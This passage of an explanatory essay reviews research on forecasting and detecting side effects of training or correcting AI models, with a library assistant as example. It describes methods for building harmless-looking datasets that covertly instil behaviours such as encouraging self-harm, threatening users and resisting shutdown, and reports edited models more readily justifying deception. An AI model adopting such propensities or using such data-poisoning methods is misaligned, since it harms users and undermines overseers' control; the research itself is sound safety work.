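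After publication, several people said online that the result was obvious. Another commenter, Colin Fraser, said he had predicted it but was still surprised. According to the commentary, he had predicted that changing some of a model's preferences would change others unpredictably. He was right, but no one would have known from his prediction to test whether a model trained on insecure code would praise Hitler.

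A surprising side effect can quickly come to look predictable. In the peer-review file for the *Nature* article *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, one referee called the spread from insecure code to hostility "very surprising". Another referee also described the effect as unexpected in their first report, but argued in the next round that it wasn't surprising, because a 2024 paper had already shown that a single internal direction in language models controls whether they refuse requests.

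Someone who knew of that earlier finding would expect a model that refuses less often. They wouldn't necessarily expect one that volunteers harmful advice to a user who asked for something harmless. The team had also trained models to comply with harmful requests, and these behaved very differently from the models trained on insecure code. Opinions collected after a result is known are therefore poor evidence of foresight. The survey is more useful than the online reactions, despite its missing numbers, because respondents gave their ratings before they knew the result.

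### Thousands of datasets with hidden effects

In 2026, Ye and colleagues tested the same kind of foresight with far more material. They built 6,575 small training datasets, each of which changes a model's behavior in a way that isn't obvious from its contents. They asked machine learning researchers to read some of the datasets and predict the effects.

They began with eight behaviors they wanted datasets to cause:

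- encouraging self-harm
- treating drinking and driving as normal
- threatening the user
- resisting being shut down
- talking as if it were the 19th century
- becoming distressed when criticized
- favoring academic careers
- siding with a superior civilization against humanity

For each behavior, they searched for sets of about 150 requests and answers that met three conditions: training on the set made a small Qwen model show the behavior more often, the set resembled ordinary training data, and a reader would not expect the effect. AI systems judged all three conditions during the search.

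One search method imitated evolution. A language model wrote short descriptions of possible datasets, such as a set of questions about personal finance, and another turned each description into requests and answers. The software trained the Qwen model on each set, tested it, and scored the set on the three conditions. It then kept the best descriptions and replaced the rest with slightly edited copies of successful ones. After 40 rounds, many sets looked harmless but still produced the behavior.

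Another method trained a model to rewrite ordinary answers so that each one pushed the Qwen model toward the behavior. Two more used a "teacher" model instructed to adopt the behavior. In one, the teacher answered unrelated questions, and filters removed every answer that hinted at the behavior. In the other, the researchers picked existing answers that became more likely when the teacher was given those instructions.

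The four methods produced 9,119 candidate datasets. Ye and colleagues had stronger AI models that played no part in the search score them again, and kept the 6,575 that still increased the intended behavior. One of these contains questions about how to thicken a stew, how to fix a printer and who designed the Hagia Sophia, all with ordinary answers. After the Qwen model was trained on it, five of the model's 80 test answers encouraged self-harm at least ambiguously. Many of the other effects were also real but small.

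### Could experts read the effects from the data?

To test human prediction, Ye and colleagues chose 64 datasets, eight for each behavior. They recruited 25 machine learning researchers and excluded four who failed an attention check by missing the effect of an obvious dataset. The remaining 21 included no non-experts; 13 were PhD students, and most of the others were researchers or students at other levels.

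Each person read eight of the datasets, along with the attention check. For each one, they first saw ten examples and could open all 150, then chose which of the eight behaviors it would cause. They spent a median of 2.6 minutes per dataset. After the study, Ye and colleagues found that each of the 64 datasets caused at least one behavior besides the intended one, so they scored the answers two ways.

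| | Named the intended behavior | Named any behavior the dataset caused |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 12.5% | 50% |
| Machine learning researchers | 21% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model | 57% | 86% |

Under both scoring methods, the researchers did only a little better than chance, and GPT-5.6 Sol did far better than they did. The paper emphasizes the more generous scores, 63% for the researchers and 86% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but these are harder to interpret because one behavior was so common. About 67% of the datasets made the trained model resist being shut down, so someone who chose that answer every time would have beaten the researchers. GPT-5.6 Sol often chose it when it missed the intended behavior, and this answer accounted for most of its gain under the generous scoring. The stricter scores give a clearer comparison, with the researchers about 8 percentage points above chance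 and GPT-5.6 Sol about 45.

The researchers had some sense of when they were guessing. Their accuracy rose with their stated confidence, and they most often described their answers as educated guesses. This awareness is useful because a person who knows that a forecast is weak has a reason to test the change.

These scores don't give the error rate for ordinary corrections, because Ye and colleagues selected the datasets to surprise people. A librarian's edits have not been picked from thousands of candidates for their hidden effects, so their consequences may be much easier to foresee. The average score also depends on the mix of datasets. Ye and colleagues deliberately included some whose effects three AI models had all identified and some whose effects all three had missed. Under the generous scoring, people were 24 points above chance on the easiest group and only 5 points above it on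 the hardest.

In another respect, the test was easier than a real forecast. Participants knew that each dataset had a side effect, and the right answer was always on their list, whereas a person editing an assistant has no such list. Ye and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, without a list. It read each dataset in the full collection and named up to four effects it expected. At least one guess fully matched the intended behavior for only 19% of the datasets, and for another 19% no guess matched even loosely. They did not test people without a list.

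Some side effects may be impossible to predict by reading the data, because they don't occur every time. When Ye and colleagues retrained the Qwen model on 540 datasets from a larger follow-up collection that used stricter rules, only 66% met the standard for the intended behavior again. Still, many of the effects also appear in other models. When the researchers trained five other models on the original collection, 72% of the datasets raised the intended behavior in all five.

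Unplanned changes also appeared after training on ordinary data, not just on datasets built to cause them. Some behaviors moved past the original threshold, which is why Ye and colleagues tightened their rules for the follow-up. A developer who fine-tunes the library's assistant on well-meant edits should therefore expect some unrelated changes, even if nobody can predict which ones.

### Can AI systems make better forecasts?

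GPT-5.6 Sol outperformed the researchers, which suggests that an AI system could do the forecasting. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a harder question than which of eight behaviors a dataset causes. Forecasters estimated the probability that training a particular model on a particular dataset would noticeably increase a particular failure, such as deception or flattery.

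To find the right answers, Chen and colleagues trained 17 models on 32 datasets and tested them for 16 kinds of failure. Some datasets contained bad answers in one subject, some contained only good answers, and others mixed bad examples into real training data. Each test had 200 multiple-choice questions, each with one misaligned option. They counted a failure as having increased only if the model chose that option significantly more often than before and the increase was larger than harmless training would explain.

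Leading AI models did poorly when they read a sample of the data and gave a probability. On a version of the test in which half the failures had increased, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 51.0%, about the same as tossing a coin. Models did no better at forecasting their own training. GPT-5.6 Sol's success with Ye and colleagues' datasets therefore depended on the form of the question, because picking a likely behavior from a list is easier than judging whether a given failure will increase.

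Chen and colleagues did better by splitting the forecast into four measurements:

1. how often the failure had increased in other training runs
2. how consistently the new data pushed toward it
3. how broadly the data pushed toward bad behavior in general
4. how often the model already showed the failure

An AI system read the data to produce the second and third measurements, and a simple statistical formula combined all four. The researchers then tested the combined system on datasets and models it had not seen, including the five most capable of the 17 models. Given one case in which a failure had increased and one in which it hadn't, the system assigned a higher probability of an increase to the correct case 80% of the time. It classified 69.7% of cases correctly on the balanced test.

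That accuracy would still produce many false alarms. Failures increased in only about 22% of the original test cases. If the system were right 70% of the time both when failures increase and when they don't, out of 100 forecasts it would catch 15 of the 22 real problems, miss seven, and raise 23 false alarms. A developer could use such warnings to decide what to test first, but a forecast of no problems would not justify skipping the tests.

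Chen and colleagues are similarly cautious, concluding that forecasts need to improve before developers can rely on them to choose training data. They used the system to find and remove suspicious examples from real training data, and the resulting models usually did better on the multiple-choice questions. In longer simulated conversations, the benefit was unclear. They also tested only fine-tuning on sets of about 1,000 examples, many more than the handful of edits a librarian would make.

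Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, compared several ways to forecast side effects. They strengthened 24 traits, such as cooperation, spite and a taste for risk, one at a time in three open models and measured how the others changed. Across all their methods of strengthening a trait, the other traits moved about a quarter as far, on average, as the target trait. The next table shows how well different forecasts matched the side effects of fine-tuning, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match in ranking.

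| Basis for the forecast | Correlation with the actual side effects |
|---|---|
| Running the same training on other models | 0.71 |
| Telling the same model, in its instructions, to show the trait | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's best forecasts | About 0.35 |
| Which traits tend to go together in people | 0.32 |
| Assuming that if one trait affects another, the reverse is also true | 0.18 |

Trying the change elsewhere predicted its side effects much better than reasoning about it did. Even a trial in which the researchers only told the model to show the trait predicted them better than a leading AI model did.

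Non-experts may judge an assistant by what they know of people. Such intuitions were right often enough to be useful, but their success was modest, so relying on them is risky. In Hunter and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning for cooperation made models less agreeable and less caring toward users, and more willing to comply with harmful requests. Someone relying on intuitions about people might have expected the models to become kinder.

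Hunter and colleagues found that models also shifted in characteristic ways whatever trait was being trained, which they call drift. One of the Qwen models drifted back toward its base version, the form it had before it was trained to be an assistant. Someone who reads only the new examples would have no reason to expect this, because it depends on the model's history.

### Ordinary users and their own corrections

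None of these studies asked ordinary users to predict what their own corrections would do to a current model. Narayan's participants and Vafa and colleagues' respondents came from the general online public, but they made predictions about systems that did not change. Only researchers predicted the effects of training, and they were judging experiments or datasets that someone else had designed.

The librarian could predict side effects better than those researchers did. She knows what patrons ask and which books the library lends, so she might realize that a ban on dosing advice would block quotations from the medical handbook. An instruction in plain words also has more predictable effects than 150 examples selected for their hidden influence. But she knows what she meant by her edit, which could make it harder for her to notice other interpretations. Existing evidence doesn't show whether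 her advantages outweigh this problem.

A direct test would be fairly simple to run. Before saving a correction, users would look through a list of past questions and mark the ones whose answers they expected to change. Researchers would then generate several answers to each question, both with and without the correction, so that they didn't mistake ordinary variation for a side effect. Finally, they would count the side effects each user had correctly predicted, missed or wrongly predicted.

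## What helps people teach well and catch side effects in time?

Even specialists are bad at predicting the side effects of training, so it is safer to prevent some of them while teaching and look for the rest before a correction reaches everyone. Researchers have developed aids for each stage, from hints that accompany the first example to automated comparisons of the old and new systems.

### Pointing to what matters

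*Demonstrating the Hidden Features That Make an Application Work* describes Gamut, a system McDaniel built for making video games by demonstration. Suppose a user wants a spaceship to keep moving in one direction. The picture of the ship doesn't show its speed or heading, so the user attaches an arrow to it, moves both to where the arrow ended, and highlights the arrow's original position to hint that it matters. Gamut can then focus on rules that connect the ship's movement to the arrow.

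A hint like this adds information that an edited reply lacks. If the librarian could highlight the dose as the reason for her two edits, the reading "never mention ibuprofen" would become much less plausible. Cima, an earlier system built by Maulsby, also accepted negative hints, which marked something as irrelevant. She could reject that reading directly by putting a negative hint on the drug's name.

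The system can also list the possible rules and let the user pick one. McDaniel thinks this works fairly well when a few short phrases can describe the choices, but not when the difference is deep inside a complicated rule. Pointing avoids that problem, but users have to know what the behavior depends on. People teaching Turvy often found this hard to explain until Turvy proposed a guess. McDaniel says he saw beginners learn to build complex data structures in Gamut within hours, but he gives no measurements of how much the hints helped.

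### Combining words with demonstrations

Speech can serve as a hint too. In *QuickLAP*, Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this with a simulated self-driving car that people could correct with a steering wheel and speech. When a driver steers away from a traffic cone, the car also leaves the middle of its lane. The movement alone doesn't show whether the driver wanted to avoid the cone or change lanes.

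QuickLAP gives each feature of the driving, such as distance from cones, a weight that represents its importance. A language model reads the driver's words and estimates which weights they concern, how much each should change, and how certain these estimates are. Each weight then changes by

s / (s + v) × (μ + vΔ)

Here Δ is how much the steering correction changed the feature, μ is the weight change the words suggest, and v is the uncertainty about the words. The value s sets how freely the weight can change and is small for features the driver didn't mention.

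Suppose a swerve raises the measure of distance from cones by 1 and lowers the measure of lane-keeping by 1. A system that learned from the swerve alone, with s = 1, would add 1 to the weight on cones and subtract 1 from the weight on lane-keeping, so the car would give less priority to staying in its lane. If the driver also says "Stay away from the cones", the values might be s = 1, v = 0.1 and μ = 2 for cones, and s = 0.01, v = 10 and μ = 0 for lane-keeping. The weight on cones then rises by about 1.9, while the weight on lane-keeping falls by only 0.01.

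Abi Nader and colleagues asked 15 non-experts to teach the car a driving style they had just watched. Each person tried three versions: one that learned only from steering, one in which only the words changed the weights, and one that combined the two. The combined version came significantly closer to the target than either other version, and participants preferred it. Words alone worked less well partly because people said things like "move to the right lane", which didn't correspond to any single feature.

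Participants also found the combined version more understandable than steering alone, but not significantly easier to use or more predictable. In the studies with people, each correction took roughly three to six seconds to record, transcribe and interpret. The paper's headline error reduction of over 70% comes from simulations with idealized instructions. In its robot-arm simulation, the reduction was about 56%.

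In *InterPReT* (Zhu, Oh and Simmons, 2026), 34 people, 29 of whom had little or no experience developing AI, taught an agent to drive in a racing game. Half gave only demonstrations, which trained a standard neural network. The others could also type instructions such as "slow down at turns". A language model turned these instructions into a small program that determined which information should affect steering and speed, and the demonstrations then set the numbers in that program.

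Everyone could test the agent and keep teaching until they were satisfied. The group that gave instructions used less driving data, averaging 5,455 recorded steps compared with 9,699 for the other group. If each recorded step is one step of the game's clock, that is about three and a half minutes of driving compared with six and a half. On the practice track, agents from both groups averaged a speed of about 50 on the study's scale, but they differed more in unfamiliar conditions.

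| Test | Extra speed of agents taught with instructions |
|---|---|
| Practice track, normal start | 1.9 (not significant) |
| Practice track, unusual starting positions and speeds | 8.5 |
| Practice track, random errors added to the controls | 11.0 |
| New tracks | 8.1 |

When Zhu and colleagues reused the participants' data but left out either the instructions or the program, the resulting agents drove worse.

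Instructions thus helped the agents generalize, but didn't noticeably help people predict that the agents would do so. The two groups had similar expectations of how their agents would drive on new tracks and rated the teaching system as equally usable. Teaching took an average of 36 minutes with instructions and 28 without, a difference that was not significant with only 17 people in each group.

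However, people could not correct a poor demonstration with words. If someone wrote "go fast" but drove slowly, the agent would learn that slow driving counts as fast.

### Asking the most useful question

When several rules fit the examples, the system can prompt the user to settle a case where the rules give different results. Mayer, Soares and colleagues (2015), in *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example*, built this into FlashProg, a tool for extracting data from text files. After a user highlights a few examples, FlashProg compares the results of its best program with those of up to ten alternatives on the user's file and prompts the user about the first difference. Someone collecting authors' names from a bibliography might have to choose between "D. Richards" and "C. D. Richards", and the answer becomes a new example.

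People made significantly fewer errors when FlashProg asked questions than when it didn't, and they took about as long. Of the 29 people who finished the study, 27 used the questions. All but one had programming experience, so the study is weak evidence about non-experts, although more experienced participants didn't make noticeably fewer errors. More than 50 others dropped out, so people who found the tool difficult may be missing from some of the results.

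A question is most useful when it divides the remaining rules as evenly as possible. If 16 rules are equally likely and the user can answer only yes or no, the most useful question leaves eight rules whichever answer the user gives.

| How the question divides the 16 rules | Average number left after the answer |
|---|---|
| 8 and 8 | 8 |
| 4 and 12 | 10 |
| 1 and 15 | 14.1 |

Dividing 16 rules in half each time leaves eight, four, two, then one, so four answers are enough. Three can't always be enough, because three yes-or-no answers have only eight possible combinations. Asking about one rule at a time could take up to 15 questions and would take more than eight on average.

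If some rules are more likely than others, the best question divides the probability evenly. Suppose a system gives the librarian's three candidate rules probabilities of 60% for "give no dosing advice", 30% for "never discuss health", and 10% for "never mention ibuprofen". It could first ask her whether the assistant should answer any of these patrons.

| Patron's question | Rules that would withhold the answer | Their total probability | Average number of questions needed if this comes first |
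|---|---|---|---|
| Who discovered ibuprofen? | "Never discuss health", "never mention ibuprofen" | 40% | 1.4 |
| Where are the books on diabetes? | "Never discuss health" | 30% | 1.7 |
| How much paracetamol may I take? | "Give no dosing advice", "never discuss health" | 90% | 1.9 |

The history question is the best one to start with, though the librarian probably would not have thought to test it. If she says the assistant should answer it, only the dosing rule remains.

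This works only if the intended rule is among the candidates and the user answers correctly. None of the three rules includes the librarian's exception for doses quoted from the library's books, so these questions would never reveal it. FlashProg has a similar limit because it considers only a few alternatives, but users can add their own examples. The librarian should likewise be able to reject all the options and explain what she wants.

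Questions can save a lot of work when the rules are complicated. Mayer's doctoral thesis proved this for programs that turn tree-shaped data into text. Asking the user questions reduced the number of examples needed from cubic to linear, so doubling the size of the problem doubles that number instead of multiplying it by eight.

A system can also ask about a feature instead of a single case. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a person teaching a robot arm to carry a coffee cup past a laptop. If the distance from the laptop varies widely between demonstrations, the person either doesn't care about it or was too busy keeping the cup upright to control it. The paper's method looks for features that vary this much, names them, and asks for more demonstrations. The robot might report that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop.

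A robot asked twelve people with moderate experience of robots for more demonstrations in three ways: giving no guidance, performing what it had learned so far, and naming the feature it was uncertain about. Naming the feature improved the learned behavior by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the other two made it slightly worse. Seeing the robot make a mistake didn't reliably show participants what to teach, because they often misjudged which feature needed attention.

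Much of this small gain came from how the system used the new demonstrations. Because people had been asked to focus on a particular feature, the system could give their demonstrations more weight for that feature. Without this weighting, naming the feature didn't improve behavior either, and when all three methods used the same weighting, the differences between them were no longer significant. Merker and colleagues also made sure that the robot always named the right feature, which a real system might not do. Naming the feature didn't measurably reduce participants' workload, and equal numbers preferred watching the robot and hearing the explanation.

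### Reading and correcting the rule

A system can also show users the rule it has learned. FlashProg could display its program in English and offer alternatives for each part. Only 13 of the 29 participants opened this view, and four of them reported using the alternatives. People made fewer errors when the view was available, although the evidence for this was weaker than for questions. Mayer and colleagues suggest that participants may simply have spent more time looking at the screen.

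Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, let users edit a program's explanations of its choices. The program, EluciDebug, looked like an email client and sorted messages into folders for hockey and baseball. For each message, it displayed the words that had influenced its choice. Users could add or remove words and drag a bar to change a word's importance. After each change, EluciDebug marked in gray any message whose predicted folder had switched, and users could undo as many changes as they liked.

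The researchers recruited 77 people who had taken at most an introductory programming course. Forty used EluciDebug, and 37 used a version that let them label messages but showed no explanations. Each version started with ten labeled messages, and participants had 30 minutes to improve it.

| | Labels only | Explanations and labels |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labeled, on average | 182 | 47 |
| F1 score of the classifier people used | 0.77 | 0.85 |
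| F1 score after retraining on every word in the labeled messages | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Score on a test of how the classifier worked, out of 24 | 10.4 | 15.8 |

People who corrected the classifier's explanations got a better classifier from far fewer labels than people who only labeled messages. But the classifiers they used considered only a small set of words. When Kulesza and colleagues retrained the classifiers on all the words, those from the label-only group did better because that group had labeled almost four times as many messages. Explanations are therefore most useful when labels are scarce or a user needs precise control.

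EluciDebug's users learned which words mattered, but most missed that the number of messages in each folder also affected predictions, even though the on-screen explanations covered this. They averaged 1.8 out of 8 on questions about it.

EluciDebug's gray marks may be its most useful feature for someone correcting a system that already works, because they show what else has changed. The study didn't test the marks separately. A library assistant has no fixed list of messages to mark, but a vendor could save past questions and mark those whose answers change after an edit.

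### Does a model's description match its behavior?

EluciDebug calculates its explanations from the same numbers that determine its predictions, so the two match closely. InterPReT's explanations are less complete. Its language model first describes the driving strategy in English and then writes a matching program. The description covers the program's structure and some fixed values, but not the numbers learned from demonstrations. One participant used the term "border" from a description in the next instruction to specify which corners counted as sharp. The description helped with that, but it could not have shown whether the agent had learned the wrong speed from a slow driver.

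A chatbot's account of its own rule is less reliable because it is another generated answer, which may not match the answers the chatbot gives patrons. In Chen and colleagues' forecasting tests, models predicted the effects of their own training no better than the effects of other models' training.

The librarian can test whether the assistant describes its own behavior accurately. She could ask it to state its rule, then have a colleague who hasn't seen her edits use that statement to predict which of 50 randomly chosen questions the assistant will decline. If all 50 predictions are right, the librarian can be 95% confident that her colleague would predict wrongly on fewer than about 6% of similar questions. A mismatch would show that either the assistant or its description needs correcting.

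### Comparing the old and new versions

Forecasts made before training can help people decide where to look for side effects, but running the old and new versions of the model on the same questions shows what changed. The questions should include both cases the correction is meant to change and cases it isn't.

| | The answer changed | The answer stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the scope | The correction worked, if the new answer is right | The correction missed this case |
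| Outside the scope | Possible side effect | As intended |

The comparison needs several replies from each version, and only changes in substance should count.

This can find only the side effects that someone thinks to look for. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, automated the search for others. Their method works in three stages:

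1. It sorts prompts into groups by topic and gives every prompt to both the old and the new model.
2. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of replies and describes how the two models differ. Another language model then uses this description to guess which model wrote each of a separate set of replies. A statistical test rejects descriptions that don't help it guess, and allows for the number of descriptions tested.
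3. A language model summarizes the patterns in the remaining descriptions.

To check the method, Pope and colleagues instructed a model to adopt one of 36 personality traits, then looked for the change using prompts about other traits. In every run, at least one description identified the right trait. They then applied the method to three real changes. The table shows how many descriptions passed the test, averaged over three runs.

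| Change to the model | 135 groups of prompts about personality and values | 50 groups of passages to complete | 15 groups of questions about common misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25 | 13 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37 | 13 |
| Removing knowledge of Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The ten edits were supposed to affect only ten facts, but the edited model often made unrelated remarks about Belarus, Albania and the Soviet Union, and described entertainers as political figures. One edit involved Tirana, the capital of Albania, which suggests that its effect had spread. The model also more readily justified harm and deception. A standard yes-or-no test showed almost no change, so the damage was visible only in longer replies.

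These differences were tendencies. Given one reply from each model, using the descriptions to pick out the edited model's reply would work about 63% to 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Finding and testing each description cost about nine cents, or around $18 for all 200 groups, which a small organization could afford.

The choice of prompts strongly affects what the method finds. After the Harry Potter change, prompts about personality revealed nothing, but giving the model passages to complete showed that it had become vaguer and less accurate. A library should therefore use its own patrons' questions. The method examines typical replies, so it can miss rare failures. It also can't determine which differences the librarian wants.

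### How many trials are enough?

Suppose a side effect spoils a share p of answers, and someone tests n questions chosen at random. The chance of missing it entirely is

(1 − p)^n

If a problem has a 1% chance of appearing in each independent trial, a tester who runs ten trials has about a 90% chance of missing it (0.99^10). The tester needs about 300 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

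| Share of answers spoiled | Chance that ten trials miss it | Trials needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 2,995 |

A quick way to estimate the last column is to divide 3 by the share of spoiled answers.

The tester also has to recognize the problem. If she notices only 80% of the spoiled answers she reads, the number of trials needed to test for a 1% side effect rises from 299 to 373. Even after 300 trials without a spoiled answer, she can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%. That could still mean nearly 500 spoiled answers a year in a library that answers 50,000 questions.

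Testing questions close to the correction can find some problems much faster. Suppose 5% of patrons' questions concern health, and the correction spoils the answers to one-fifth of those but no others. That is only 1% of all questions, but testing 14 random health questions would give a 95% chance of finding at least one spoiled answer. The librarian also needs to test a random sample of all questions, because the health questions don't cover topics such as opening hours or book reservations.

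### Taking the librarian's correction through these steps

Researchers have mostly tested these aids separately and on simpler systems, so combining them for a library assistant is an extrapolation. The librarian would first save the current instructions, then add her rule that the assistant should not give medicine doses for people or animals, along with the reason, which is that the library doesn't give medical advice. She would allow doses quoted from a named book in the collection and ask the assistant to answer other health questions as before. She could include her ibuprofen edits and an approved reply about diabetes books as examples. She should make no other changes at the same time because, as McDaniel points out, it is hard to tell what each change did when several are made together.

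Next, she would ask a language model for questions where her instruction could reasonably be interpreted in more than one way. One might be "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?", which asks for medical advice but not a dose. Another might be how much caffeine a cup of coffee contains. Her answers would clarify the rule and could be saved as tests. She would also ask the assistant to restate the rule, and have her colleague check that restatement against the assistant's replies.

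The vendor would then run the old and new instructions on 300 random past questions and another 50 about health. Software could highlight pairs of answers that differ in substance, but the librarian should also read some of the others in case it missed something. Reading all 300 random pairs at 20 seconds each would take her 100 minutes.

Suppose nine of the 300 answers changed. Six now leave out the dose, as she intended, but three leave out harmless information, such as how much fertilizer to give tomatoes. She would narrow the instruction to medicines and test it on 300 new questions. Reusing the first set could mislead her, as repeated testing on the same 100 reviews misled participants in Wu and colleagues' study.

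If the new sample showed no unwanted changes, she could begin a trial in one-tenth of conversations. For the first few days, staff could approve each refusal before the patron sees it, much as Eager's stepping mode paused before each action. At 100 questions a day, the trial would cover ten and take 30 days to reach 300. A larger share would give results sooner but expose more patrons to any mistakes. She should decide beforehand what would end the trial, such as two refusals of harmless questions, so that she isn't tempted to excuse problems.

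Someone with permission to restore the old instructions should be available throughout the trial, including on weekends, and should practice restoring them before the trial starts. If the vendor fine-tuned the assistant instead, the vendor would need to keep the earlier weights. Restoring the earlier version changes only future replies, so the library should record which version answered each patron in case it needs to contact someone who received a bad answer. The library can reuse the saved questions when the vendor replaces the underlying model.
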